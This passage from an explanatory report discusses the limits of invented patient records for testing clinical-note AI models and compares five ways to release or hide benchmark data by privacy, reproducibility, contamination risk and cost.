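Testing a model on invented records cannot show how it handles the flaws in real ones. Park and colleagues did not deliberately omit information or add contradictions or documentation errors, whereas repeated text and unclear dates in BRIE's notes were part of what made its questions hard. Synthetic Hospital's mix of diseases also comes from teaching material, which may under-represent rare or atypical cases. A hospital could use Synthetic Hospital to check whether a system works at all, but not to estimate how often it would fail on the hospital's own patients.

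Invented records can also be contaminated. The team keeps the answers for 268 patients behind its own scoring system, which helps. But it built those patients from public teaching material too, and a model may have learned the original exam questions and their answers.

### Five ways to run a test

A benchmark author can combine arrangements, for example by publishing invented records for developers to practise on, giving approved researchers a set of real records, and keeping a third set hidden. The table compares the arrangements for tests based on clinical notes.

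| Arrangement | Privacy | Reproducibility | Contamination | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Weakest; nobody can recall the copies | Anyone can rerun the test and check the answers | Likely, as developers train on public text | Cheap to run; patients carry the risk |
| Credentialed download | Users are known and bound by contract, but copies still leak | Good for approved users; newcomers may wait months | Less likely; leaks and separately published answers remain a problem | Staff to review applicants |
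| Secure environment | Strong if someone checks what leaves | Approved users can rerun the test while the platform stays open | Unlikely if the notes stay inside | High; computing and export checks |
| Hidden test | Strongest for real records, though detailed scores can reveal facts | Weak; outsiders cannot check the questions or answers | Least likely, unless the hospital sends the items to a model's maker | High for as long as the test runs |
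| Synthetic records | Very little risk if made from teaching material; more if a model imitated real notes | Anyone can rerun the test, but the scores may not hold for real patients | Likely for public items; the source material may be public too | Cheap to share; physicians must check realism and answers |
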